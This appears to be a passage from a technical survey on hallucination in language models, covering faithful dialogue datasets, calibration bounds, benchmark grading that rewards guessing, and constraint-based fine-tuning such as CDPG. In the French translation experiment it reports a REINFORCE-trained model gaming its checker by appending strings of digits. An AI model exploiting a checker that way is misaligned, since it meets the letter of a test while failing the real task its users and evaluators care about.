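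Deng and colleagues trained T5 on FaithDial with this loss and compared it with earlier results for plain T5 and for control codes. The Q² metric generates questions from the reply and checks whether the evidence gives the same answers. For the human ratings, three people scored, on a scale from 1 to 5, replies to 100 conversations.

| | T5 | Control codes | Focus learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge F1 (overlap with the evidence) | 59.2 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
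| Q², version based on NLI | 79.5 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| Faithfulness, human rating | 2.80 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| Informativeness, human rating | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.44 |
| Fluency, human rating | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3.59 |

Human-rated faithfulness improved by about a third of a point, and control codes also achieved more than half of that gain. Overlap with the evidence rose most, which is unsurprising because the weights favour words that resemble the evidence. On the original Wizard of Wikipedia, the Q² score rose by about 2 points for both seen and unseen topics.

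The method is also sensitive to the choice of weights. A simpler version, which doubled the weight of every token with relevance above 0.5, lowered Knowledge F1 to 52.6, from 57.2 without weighting. Relevance is also only a rough indicator of truth. A wrong year in a human reply may be nearly as similar to the evidence as the right one, and the loss would then train the model to repeat the error. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method of locating important words may be noisy.

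### Copying and rephrasing

A model can satisfy nearly all of these measures by repeating the evidence. Suppose a user says they have brewed beer at home, and the evidence defines homebrewing as making beer on a small scale for personal use. Reciting the definition would be faithful but odd. A FaithDial worker instead wrote, "So you just brew enough for yourself?", which uses the same fact to continue the conversation but shares almost no words with the evidence.

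Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, measured how much rephrasing is lost when models become more faithful. Their method edits a trained model's parameters and adds no loss term. They first fine-tune a dialogue model with parameters $\theta_0$, then train a copy of it further on hallucinated replies. The difference $\tau$ between the copy and the original shows which way the parameters move as the model learns to hallucinate, and the method moves them the other way:

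$$\theta' = (1-s)\,\theta_0 - s\,\tau, \qquad s = \frac{\lambda_1 f_\tau}{\lambda_0 f_{\theta_0} + \lambda_1 f_\tau}$$

The share $s$ varies by parameter. Each $f$ is an average squared gradient, which estimates how strongly a small change in that parameter alters the output. The developer chooses the weights $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$. Parameters that matter mainly for ordinary conversation have a small $s$ and hardly change. For Wizard of Wikipedia, the hallucinated replies came from the FaithDial workers' labels, so this method also depends on human annotation.

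Three graduate students rated 218 replies per system. The base model was Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

| Wizard of Wikipedia | Supported by the evidence | Rephrased | Cooperativeness (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 72.3% | 19% | 1.74 |
| Control codes | 85.5% | 12% | 1.58 |
| Control codes and weight removal | 96.8% | 8% | 1.50 |
| Weight removal and rephrasing expert | 75.1% | 25% | 1.62 |

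The most faithful system in the table produced almost no unsupported replies, but raters judged 92% of its replies substantially copied. To reduce copying, Daheim and colleagues trained another copy of the model on human replies that used the evidence without repeating long stretches of it, and added the resulting change to the parameters. This version rephrased a larger share of its replies than plain Flan-T5, but support for the replies improved by only 2.8 points. On a second dataset of customer-service conversations, it rephrased less than plain Flan-T5.

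FaithDial largely avoided this trade-off. Training on the rewritten replies made T5 more faithful and more cooperative, and raised its rating for rephrasing from 1.95 to 2.43 out of 4. The likely reason is that the original data contain few replies that are both faithful and freely worded, so methods that steer a model towards the faithful ones also steer it towards copying. The FaithDial workers wrote replies that are both. When Daheim and colleagues applied weight removal to a model trained on FaithDial, its Q² score did not change.

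### Facts the model does not know

A true, well-phrased training reply can still be a bad target if it states a fact that the model has no way of knowing. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions with no evidence in the input. Hallucination here means a false answer.

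To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned models on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the models on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, left most of the unknown facts unlearned and did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything and become less accurate. A linear formula fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

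$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

The two counts are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $N$ is the size of the training set. For a set that is half unknown, the formula predicts that learning the unknown half lowers accuracy by 4.15 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Training only on unknown facts lowered accuracy far more. On questions the original model had reliably answered, accuracy dropped from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

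Gekhman and colleagues think that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Their evidence is that learning unknown facts of one type, such as where places are, also hurt accuracy on other types, such as who founded a company, although the coefficient was smaller (−3.0 instead of −8.3). The 2026 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues point instead to interference between similar facts, since new facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting, though a general habit of guessing should have developed there too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites further evidence of interference: after learning new facts, models give the new answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts.

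Both accounts concern facts that the model knew before. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) considers questions the model could never answer. A model that cannot learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its loss by learning what those answers look like on average. The paper predicts that the model will then give this "blind guess" in response to any unfamiliar question.

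They tested the idea on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one multiple-choice experiment, the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, in equal shares. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C as the questions became less familiar. In another experiment, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

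Rewards had a similar effect. With 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, a blind guess among four options averages −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3 and abstained when it scored 0.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried the "I don't know" labels on the training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. The model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and this accuracy did not fall with longer training. But at the early stopping point it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% without the new labels. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions.

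FaithDial contains many replies that admit ignorance, because the workers wrote one wherever the evidence did not answer the question. On 200 such questions, T5 trained on FaithDial with the contrastive term responded appropriately 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for T5 trained on the original data with loss truncation. The two systems differ in their loss as well as their data, so the new replies may not explain the whole gap.

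One set of rewritten replies can serve many models, because whether a document answers a question does not depend on the model. But what a model knows has to be measured separately for each model. Measuring this for PaLM 2-S took 170 runs per question, more than 15 million in total, and relied on short answers that a program can compare with the correct one. Gekhman and colleagues leave open how to do the same for the long replies that people usually want from a dialogue model.

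## Why a calibrated model must state some falsehoods

Correcting the training data can't remove every falsehood, because a calibrated model makes errors about facts that follow no pattern even if its training text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the original version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where the error rate depends on how often such facts recur in the training data. Hallucination here means a false statement, because the model in their theorem gets no evidence or prompt.

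Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Their example is a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. But if a model writes whole sentences using the same probabilities, most of its sentences about people's lunches will be false.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole statements rather than individual tokens, because a model can phrase one fact in many ways. Older language models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated word by word, but mostly produced gibberish.

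Let $p(y)$ be the share of statement $y$ among all statements in real text, and $g(y)$ the probability that the model generates it. Put all statements with the same $g(y)$ into one bin $B$. The miscalibration of the model is

$$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{B} \big|\,p(B) - g(B)\,\big|$$

where $p(B)$ and $g(B)$ are the totals for the bin. It is 0 for a calibrated model and can't exceed 1.

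Suppose only four statements are possible. In real text, A makes up 50% of statements, B 30% and C 20%, while D is false and never occurs. A model generates A half the time and B, C and D one sixth of the time each. B, C and D share a bin because the model gives them equal probability, and together they make up half of real text and half of the model's output. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, yet it states a falsehood one time in six. Calibration only requires the right total for each bin, so a model can be calibrated without distinguishing the true statements in a bin from the false ones.

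### Missing mass and the bound

Any training set, however large, will be missing some true statements. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement drawn from real text is one of these. Nobody can observe it directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it from the facts that appear exactly once in the training set.

Suppose 1,000 training documents state one fact each, and 200 of them state a fact that no other document contains. A document removed at random has a 20% chance of stating a fact that appears in none of the other 999. The removed document can stand in for a new one, so the estimated missing mass, the probability that a new document states an unseen fact, is also 0.2. Kalai and Vempala call this 20% share the monofact estimate, $\widehat{MF}$.

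With $H$ for the set of false statements and $n$ for the number of training documents, the bound is

$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any training algorithm. In words, the model hallucinates at least as often as the monofact estimate, less its miscalibration and two correction terms. The proof assumes that

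- each document contains at most one fact, all of them are true, and the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change;
- plausible false statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least $e^s$;
- after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and all have the same expected frequency in real text.

For the 1,000 documents, the estimate of 0.2 suggests that a calibrated model will err about a fifth of the time, but the guaranteed minimum is much lower. At 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$), the last term is 0.196, so the lower bound is only about 0.004. With a million documents and the same share of single appearances, the last term shrinks to 0.006 and the bound rises to about 0.194. Both bounds assume that there are enough false statements to make the other correction negligible. With a million falsehoods per fact, that correction is 0.0003,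 but with the 364 wrong dates for each person's birthday, it is 0.82, which makes the bound useless at that confidence level.

The proof has three steps. First, all the training statements are true, so every false statement is unseen. Second, a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, a quantity called the missing mass. A bin can mix seen and unseen statements, which lets a little probability shift to the seen ones, but the unseen ones are far more numerous. Third, the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

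No one can prove a much higher lower bound in general. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that, in the example, would repeat a random training fact 80% of the time and produce a random unseen statement the other 20%. Although it would be a terrible language model, it is close to calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

The bound differs by type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches state something that appears only once, a calibrated model can be expected to invent about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. They also exclude facts that follow from rules, such as 17 < 252395.

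### From judging statements to generating them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound by comparing two tasks, generating statements and judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half of the items come from real text, and so are valid, and the other half are random false statements. Any language model can take this test by accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|H|$, where $|H|$ is the number of false statements. If $e$ is its error rate on the test and $|F|$ the number of valid statements, then

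$$g(H) \;\ge\; 2e - \frac{|F|}{|H|} - \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's output and real text in the total share of accepted statements. It is a weak form of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from adding two kinds of mistake. If the model accepts a share $a$ of the false statements, it gives each of them a probability above $1/|H|$, so they make up at least a share $a$ of its output. If it rejects valid statements that make up a share $b$ of real text, calibration requires rejected statements to make up about the same share of its output. Valid statements can account for at most $|F|/|H|$ of that output, and the rest is false. The test weights the two kinds of mistake equally, so $e = (a+b)/2$ and the hallucination rate is about $a + b = 2e$.

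This version also covers errors with other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as four tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly. A better model can therefore avoid this error, but no model can work out a birthday missing from its training data.

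For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the earlier result still holds when the model answers prompts and may reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The term for the 364 wrong dates per person now subtracts only 0.005 from this bound, but the sampling term subtracts more. At 99% confidence, a calibrated model's error rate is at least 0.08 with a million training examples and at least 0.18 with a hundred million.

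Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the bound, because in this model of the data people decline to answer at rates unrelated to what the language model has learned. Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" labels worked better because they marked the facts that their particular model had not learned.

### Why the likelihood loss leads to calibration

Suppose the statements to which a model assigns high probability make up 80% of real text but only 70% of its output. If we multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$ and rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1, the likelihood loss changes with $s$ at a rate of $0.7 - 0.8 = -0.1$ at $s = 1$, so a small increase in $s$ lowers the loss. The size of this slope is $\Delta$. A model at a minimum of the loss must therefore have $\Delta = 0$, if it is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

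There is some evidence that this happens in practice. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But choosing among four options differs from generating statements, and Kalai and Vempala concede that their measure takes too much computation for many models.

A language model can have a low loss and still rarely hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that writes "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the other 1%. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most $\log 100$, or 4.6, per document, which is little for a long document. This model is badly calibrated and useless, but it shows that a model can give up calibration with only a small increase in loss.

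### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala note that the bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it is not calibrated to human text. Developers can also train a model away from calibration after pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

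*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues the opposite with a proof from computability theory. The proof lists all possible language models, in every state of training, and all possible questions. It then defines the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than either of the first two models' answers, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on infinitely many questions, however good its training.

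But the proof constructs the right answers so that the models fail, and it does not show how often anyone would ask those questions. It also counts "I don't know" as an error, since it differs from the right answer. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can still be very rare in practice.

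Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. For facts distributed like this, collecting more text would reduce the missing mass very slowly.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Models that can abstain still guess, even after developers have trained them to be truthful. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and even a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gives only partial credit for abstaining.

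Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, illustrate the effect. The table uses figures that Kalai and colleagues published for two OpenAI models. The last row subtracts one point for each error:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

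A larger penalty for errors also raises the confidence a model needs before it should answer. As in the reward scheme that He and colleagues modified, a penalty of $L$ points makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3 points. Without a penalty, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above zero. Giving $L/(1+L)$ points for abstaining and nothing for an error has the same effect, and Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to explain in a prompt.

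Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that developers should apply this to the main benchmarks, not just to special hallucination tests. A model could then use the stated penalty to decide whether to guess or abstain. Training can help with this. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, models trained to state their confidence made fewer errors on mathematics problems as the required confidence rose.

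The 2026 paper also tested a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The result clearly demonstrates the incentive, but it does not establish how much of the hallucination in current models results from developers following it.

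### Experiments with deliberate miscalibration

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, making it less calibrated in the right way should make it hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using small models whose training data they controlled. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film facts, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By repeating some facts more than others, they varied the share that appeared only once, called the monofact rate. As this rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed well below the monofact rate partly because miscalibration rose too.

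They then counted 312 of 5,000 training examples twice, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every example twice had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same.

Miao and Kearns ran a more realistic test by fine-tuning versions of T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies. They trained a small T5 model normally for the first two thirds of the time, then counted a random 5% of the examples ten times in the likelihood loss. The model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. They report no loss of accuracy, but they compare the model with itself just before the change. With ordinary training, accuracy in completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" continued to improve slowly, while the hallucination rate stayed high.

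The results depended on the type of model. In GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, hallucinations increased when the extra weight came late in training and fell by 8–10% when it came early. Early weighting had made no difference to T5's final hallucination rate. Applying the extra weight both early and late helped neither model. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may generate the repeated facts too often, so some of the improvement may come from less varied output, which helps little when a user asks about a particular person.

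### Saying anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating simply by giving up calibration. They proved that under most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions it can't, unless it also stops producing statements that are absent from its training data. They call the probability of such statements the innovation rate, $g(U)$, where $U$ is the set of unseen statements. If at most $K$ statements are true, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

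$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

Suppose 1,000 statements are true, a million are unseen, and the model produces an unseen statement 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 9.8% of its output is false. The formula for this bound does not include calibration, which matters only because a calibrated model has to produce unseen statements whenever there is missing mass.

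Das and Srivastava also drop the assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Without it, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, which leaves open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. The new bound does not depend on the size of the training set. But to express it through the missing mass, Das and Srivastava have to divide by $K+1$. With 1,000 true statements and a missing mass of 0.2, the resulting lower bound on the hallucination rate is at most 0.0002, which is too small to matter much in practice.

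The result also depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that works out a new sum correctly, for example, has produced an unseen statement without hallucinating. Das and Srivastava tried to test a less artificial case by training simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review, and the share of failures closely followed the innovation rate. However, the judges did not assess whether the text was true, and such simple models tend to produce nonsense whenever they depart from their training text.

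Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination even if the model keeps saying new things. If feedback from people or a checker carries information about which unseen statements are true, the assumption no longer holds.

### Consequences for added loss terms

Kalai and Vempala's theorem holds for any algorithm that learns only from the training statements, so it still applies if a developer changes the loss. Suppose 20% of a million training facts appear once, and the developer wants a hallucination rate of 5% on facts of this type. The model's miscalibration must then be at least about 0.14. The likelihood loss favours calibration, so an auxiliary loss that reduces hallucination on these facts has to work against the likelihood loss. This conflict does not arise for facts that recur often or follow from rules.

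Das and Srivastava's argument implies that the added term must also move probability from unseen statements to either facts the model has learned or "I don't know". Penalising individual errors may not do this, since MixCL's penalty on "Montreal" also raises the probability of "London".

A KL penalty limits how far any added loss term or reward can move the model. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between the trained model's distribution over statements and the reference model's is 0.02, the two models' hallucination rates can differ by at most 0.1. If the reference model hallucinates 20% of the time, the trained model must hallucinate at least 10% of the time.

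None of these bounds on recalled facts applies to faithfulness. If the evidence is in the prompt, a program can in principle check each reply against it and discard unsupported ones, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why such errors must occur. For example, missing mass does not explain why T5 hallucinated in 23.2% of its replies after training on FaithDial. Retrieval can turn a question of recall into one of faithfulness, but only if the search finds the fact. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

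## Building a factual constraint into the target distribution

If a program checks each reply against the evidence and discards the ones that fail, the remaining replies follow a new probability distribution. In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) train a model to produce this distribution directly, so that few replies need discarding. Their method, conditional distributional policy gradients (CDPG), starts from a yes-or-no condition, works out what an ideal model would do, and only then chooses a loss. They tested it on translation, news summaries and computer code, and left dialogue to future work.

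### The closest distribution that meets the constraint

Write $a(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the pretrained model gives to reply $y$ in context $x$, and $b(x, y)$ for the checker's verdict, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Many useless models would always pass. One that answered every message with "Hello" would never contradict its persona. Korbak and colleagues therefore look for the distribution that always passes and otherwise stays as close as possible to the pretrained model, so that it keeps the model's fluency and variety. The answer is

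$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{a(y \mid x)\, b(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} a(y \mid x)\, b(x,y)$$

$Z(x)$ is the probability that a reply from the pretrained model passes the filter. Replies that fail get a probability of zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. A perfectly learned control code has the same effect, but here the filter applies to the model's own replies instead of human ones.

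To see why this is the closest distribution, take any other distribution $q$ that only produces passing replies, and measure its distance from the pretrained model by the KL divergence, the average of $\log(q/a)$ over replies drawn from $q$. For passing replies, $a = Z p$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{Z(x)\, p(y \mid x)} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \log Z(x)$$

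The last term does not depend on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the distance is smallest when $q = p$.

In an invented example for the earlier character whose only pets are two cats, the pretrained model gives the whole reply "I have two cats" a probability of 0.3, "Yes, a pair of cats" 0.1, "I have two dogs" 0.4 and "No pets, sadly" 0.2. The probabilities of the two true replies sum to $Z = 0.4$, so the target gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The unlikelihood penalty on "dogs" also made "horses" more likely, but this target gives zero probability to every false reply that the checker detects.

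### Training towards the target

The formula scores finished replies but gives no direct way to write one, because the checker judges complete replies and the model has to choose each word before the rest exists. Resampling from the pretrained model until a reply passes would produce exactly the right distribution, but it takes $1/Z(x)$ attempts on average. CDPG instead trains a second model, $\pi_\theta$, which starts as a copy of the first. The loss is

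$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the likelihood loss with the target distribution in place of the human reply. Since drawing replies from $p$ is expensive, the algorithm draws them from $\pi_\theta$ and corrects for the difference with weights. In the translation and summary experiments, each round went as follows:

1. Draw 32 contexts and let $\pi_\theta$ write 32 replies to each.
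2. Run the checker on every reply, and compute the probability that the pretrained model gives it.
3. For each context, estimate $Z(x)$ as the average of $a\,b/\pi_\theta$ over the 32 replies.
4. Give each reply the weight $w = a\,b \,/\, \big(\pi_\theta\,(\hat Z + \epsilon)\big)$, where a small $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.
5. Adjust $\theta$ to raise $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each reply in proportion to its weight.

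In the first round of the cats example, both true replies have a weight of 2.5 and both false ones have a weight of 0. Suppose the model later says "I have two cats" 90% of the time and "Yes, a pair of cats" only 5%. Their weights are now 0.83 and 5, so training reinforces the rarer reply much more strongly each time the model produces it, and the ratio of their probabilities moves back towards three to one. A plain reward would give both replies 1 point, so it would not restore that ratio.

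Estimating $Z$ separately for each context matters because some contexts are much harder than others. If 80% of replies pass in one context and 5% in another, a method that ignored $Z$ would give the easy context 16 times as much influence on training. When Korbak and colleagues used a single running average for all contexts instead, the method did clearly worse on translation and summarization.

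### Digits in French translations

For the translation test, Korbak and colleagues trained a small version of T5 on 5,000 English sentences from the European Parliament that contained number words. A French translation passed if it contained the matching digit for every number word in the English, such as "2" for "two". This condition has little to do with truth, but it is easy to check, and T5 almost never meets it because it normally writes number words such as "deux".

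Only 0.6% of translations passed before training. If every sentence had that pass rate, all 32 attempts would fail for about 82% of sentences, and the model learns nothing from a sentence in a round where every attempt fails. Even so, after training, about 70% of translations of 5,000 new sentences passed. Word overlap with human translations hardly fell, and some drop was unavoidable because the human translators had also written the numbers as words.

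The researchers compared CDPG with two kinds of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, the simplest, used the checker's verdict as its only reward, and the model learned to pass by appending digits. Given a sentence about attending six hearings, it produced a few characters of French and then a long string of digits that included a 6. Overlap with the human translations collapsed. The other kind added a KL penalty with an automatically adjusted weight, which kept the model so close to the original that the pass rate did not improve.

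The string of digits meets the constraint, so CDPG's checker would have passed it too. CDPG avoids such strings because the pretrained model gives them almost no probability, and the target only removes replies and rescales the rest. The pretrained model therefore guards against nonsense that passes the checker, but not against fluent falsehoods, which it may give fairly high probability.

The checker also wrongly rejected some good translations. A source sentence describes Turkey as "a particularly thorny question, and one that has been cause for most debate". "One" is a pronoun here, but the checker still required a 1 in the translation. It rejected sensible French from the original model, CDPG and two other methods, and passed only REINFORCE's output, which turns into digits partway through.

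### Names in news summaries

The summary test was closer to factual accuracy, although it measured only a narrow part of faithfulness. The same T5 model summarised articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. With $N(\cdot)$ for the set of names that a recognition program finds in a text, the constraint was

$$b(x,y) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad |N(y)| \ge 4 \;\text{ and }\; N(y) \subseteq N(x)$$

The summary had to contain at least four names, and every name in it had to appear in the article. Without the minimum, a summary with no names would pass. The program counted names of people, places, organisations, nationalities and events, and ignored dates and numbers.

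Korbak and colleagues report curves showing that CDPG training increased both the number of names in the summaries and the share of those names that occurred in the article. The summaries also became more similar to human ones, although the training never used human summaries. The researchers think the original model had mentioned too few names. Summaries from the model trained with REINFORCE contained many more names, but the share that came from the article did not increase.

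All of these scores come from programs, which cannot detect every error. One article is about a boy, Sammy Griner, whose father Justin needs a kidney transplant. Laney Griner, Justin's wife and Sammy's mother, has started a campaign to pay for it. The CDPG model's summary mentions Justin and then describes the campaign's founder as "Laney Griner, his wife and mother", which wrongly makes her Justin's mother too. The original model had made the same mistake without naming her, so training added her correct name but left the error in place.

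A check on names cannot detect a reply that swaps the participants in an event. If the source says that Anna sued Ben, the reply "Ben sued Anna" contains only names from the source. If the reply also named the right judge and the right city, the total would be four and it would pass. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) sorts factual errors in summaries into types. This one would be an entity error, because the source expresses the relation but the reply gets the participants wrong. The name check would also miss the wrong verb in "Anna thanked Ben", or events in the wrong order. Because it ignores dates, it would accept BART's false statement that Thierry Henry was born in 1931.

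The check also rejects some accurate text. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) warns that a name missing from the source is not necessarily wrong. CDPG's summary of an article about the footballer Steven Pienaar failed the constraint even though everything in it agrees with the article, probably because the program recognised fewer than four names.

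### What a KL penalty gives instead

Developers who train large models with rewards usually don't write down a target distribution. They maximise the reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. With the checker's verdict as the reward, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, a)$$

This objective has a target distribution too, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove. Define

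$$p_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{a(y \mid x)\, e^{b(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

where $Z_\beta(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\log a + b/\beta = \log p_\beta + \log Z_\beta$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta) + \beta \log Z_\beta(x)$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so the best possible model is $p_\beta$. Compared with the pretrained model, it multiplies the odds of a passing reply by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the checker makes no mistakes and the pretrained model errs at rate $h$, the new error rate is

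$$h_\beta = \frac{h}{h + (1-h)\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

In the cats example, $h$ is 0.6:

| Reply | Pretrained model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Yes, a pair of cats | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| I have two dogs | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| No pets, sadly | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00002 | 0 |
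| All false replies | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.00007 | 0 |

The error rate never reaches zero, because $e^{1/\beta}$ is finite for every positive $\beta$, but this hardly matters at $\beta = 0.1$. A more practical problem is that the same $\beta$ affects easy and hard questions very differently. With $\beta = 0.2$, an error rate of 60% falls to 1%, but an error rate of 99% falls only to 40%.

Making $\beta$ smaller brings the optimum closer to the hard constraint. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that $p_\beta$ tends to $a \times b$ as $\beta$ approaches zero. But if $\beta$ is exactly zero, only the reward is left, so all models that always pass are equally good, including one that writes strings of digits.

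Training with a small $\beta$ can also make a model repetitive. The objective above minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta)$, which is an average over the model's own replies, so the penalty for never producing some acceptable replies is small. CDPG minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, which becomes large if the model gives almost no probability to replies that the target includes.

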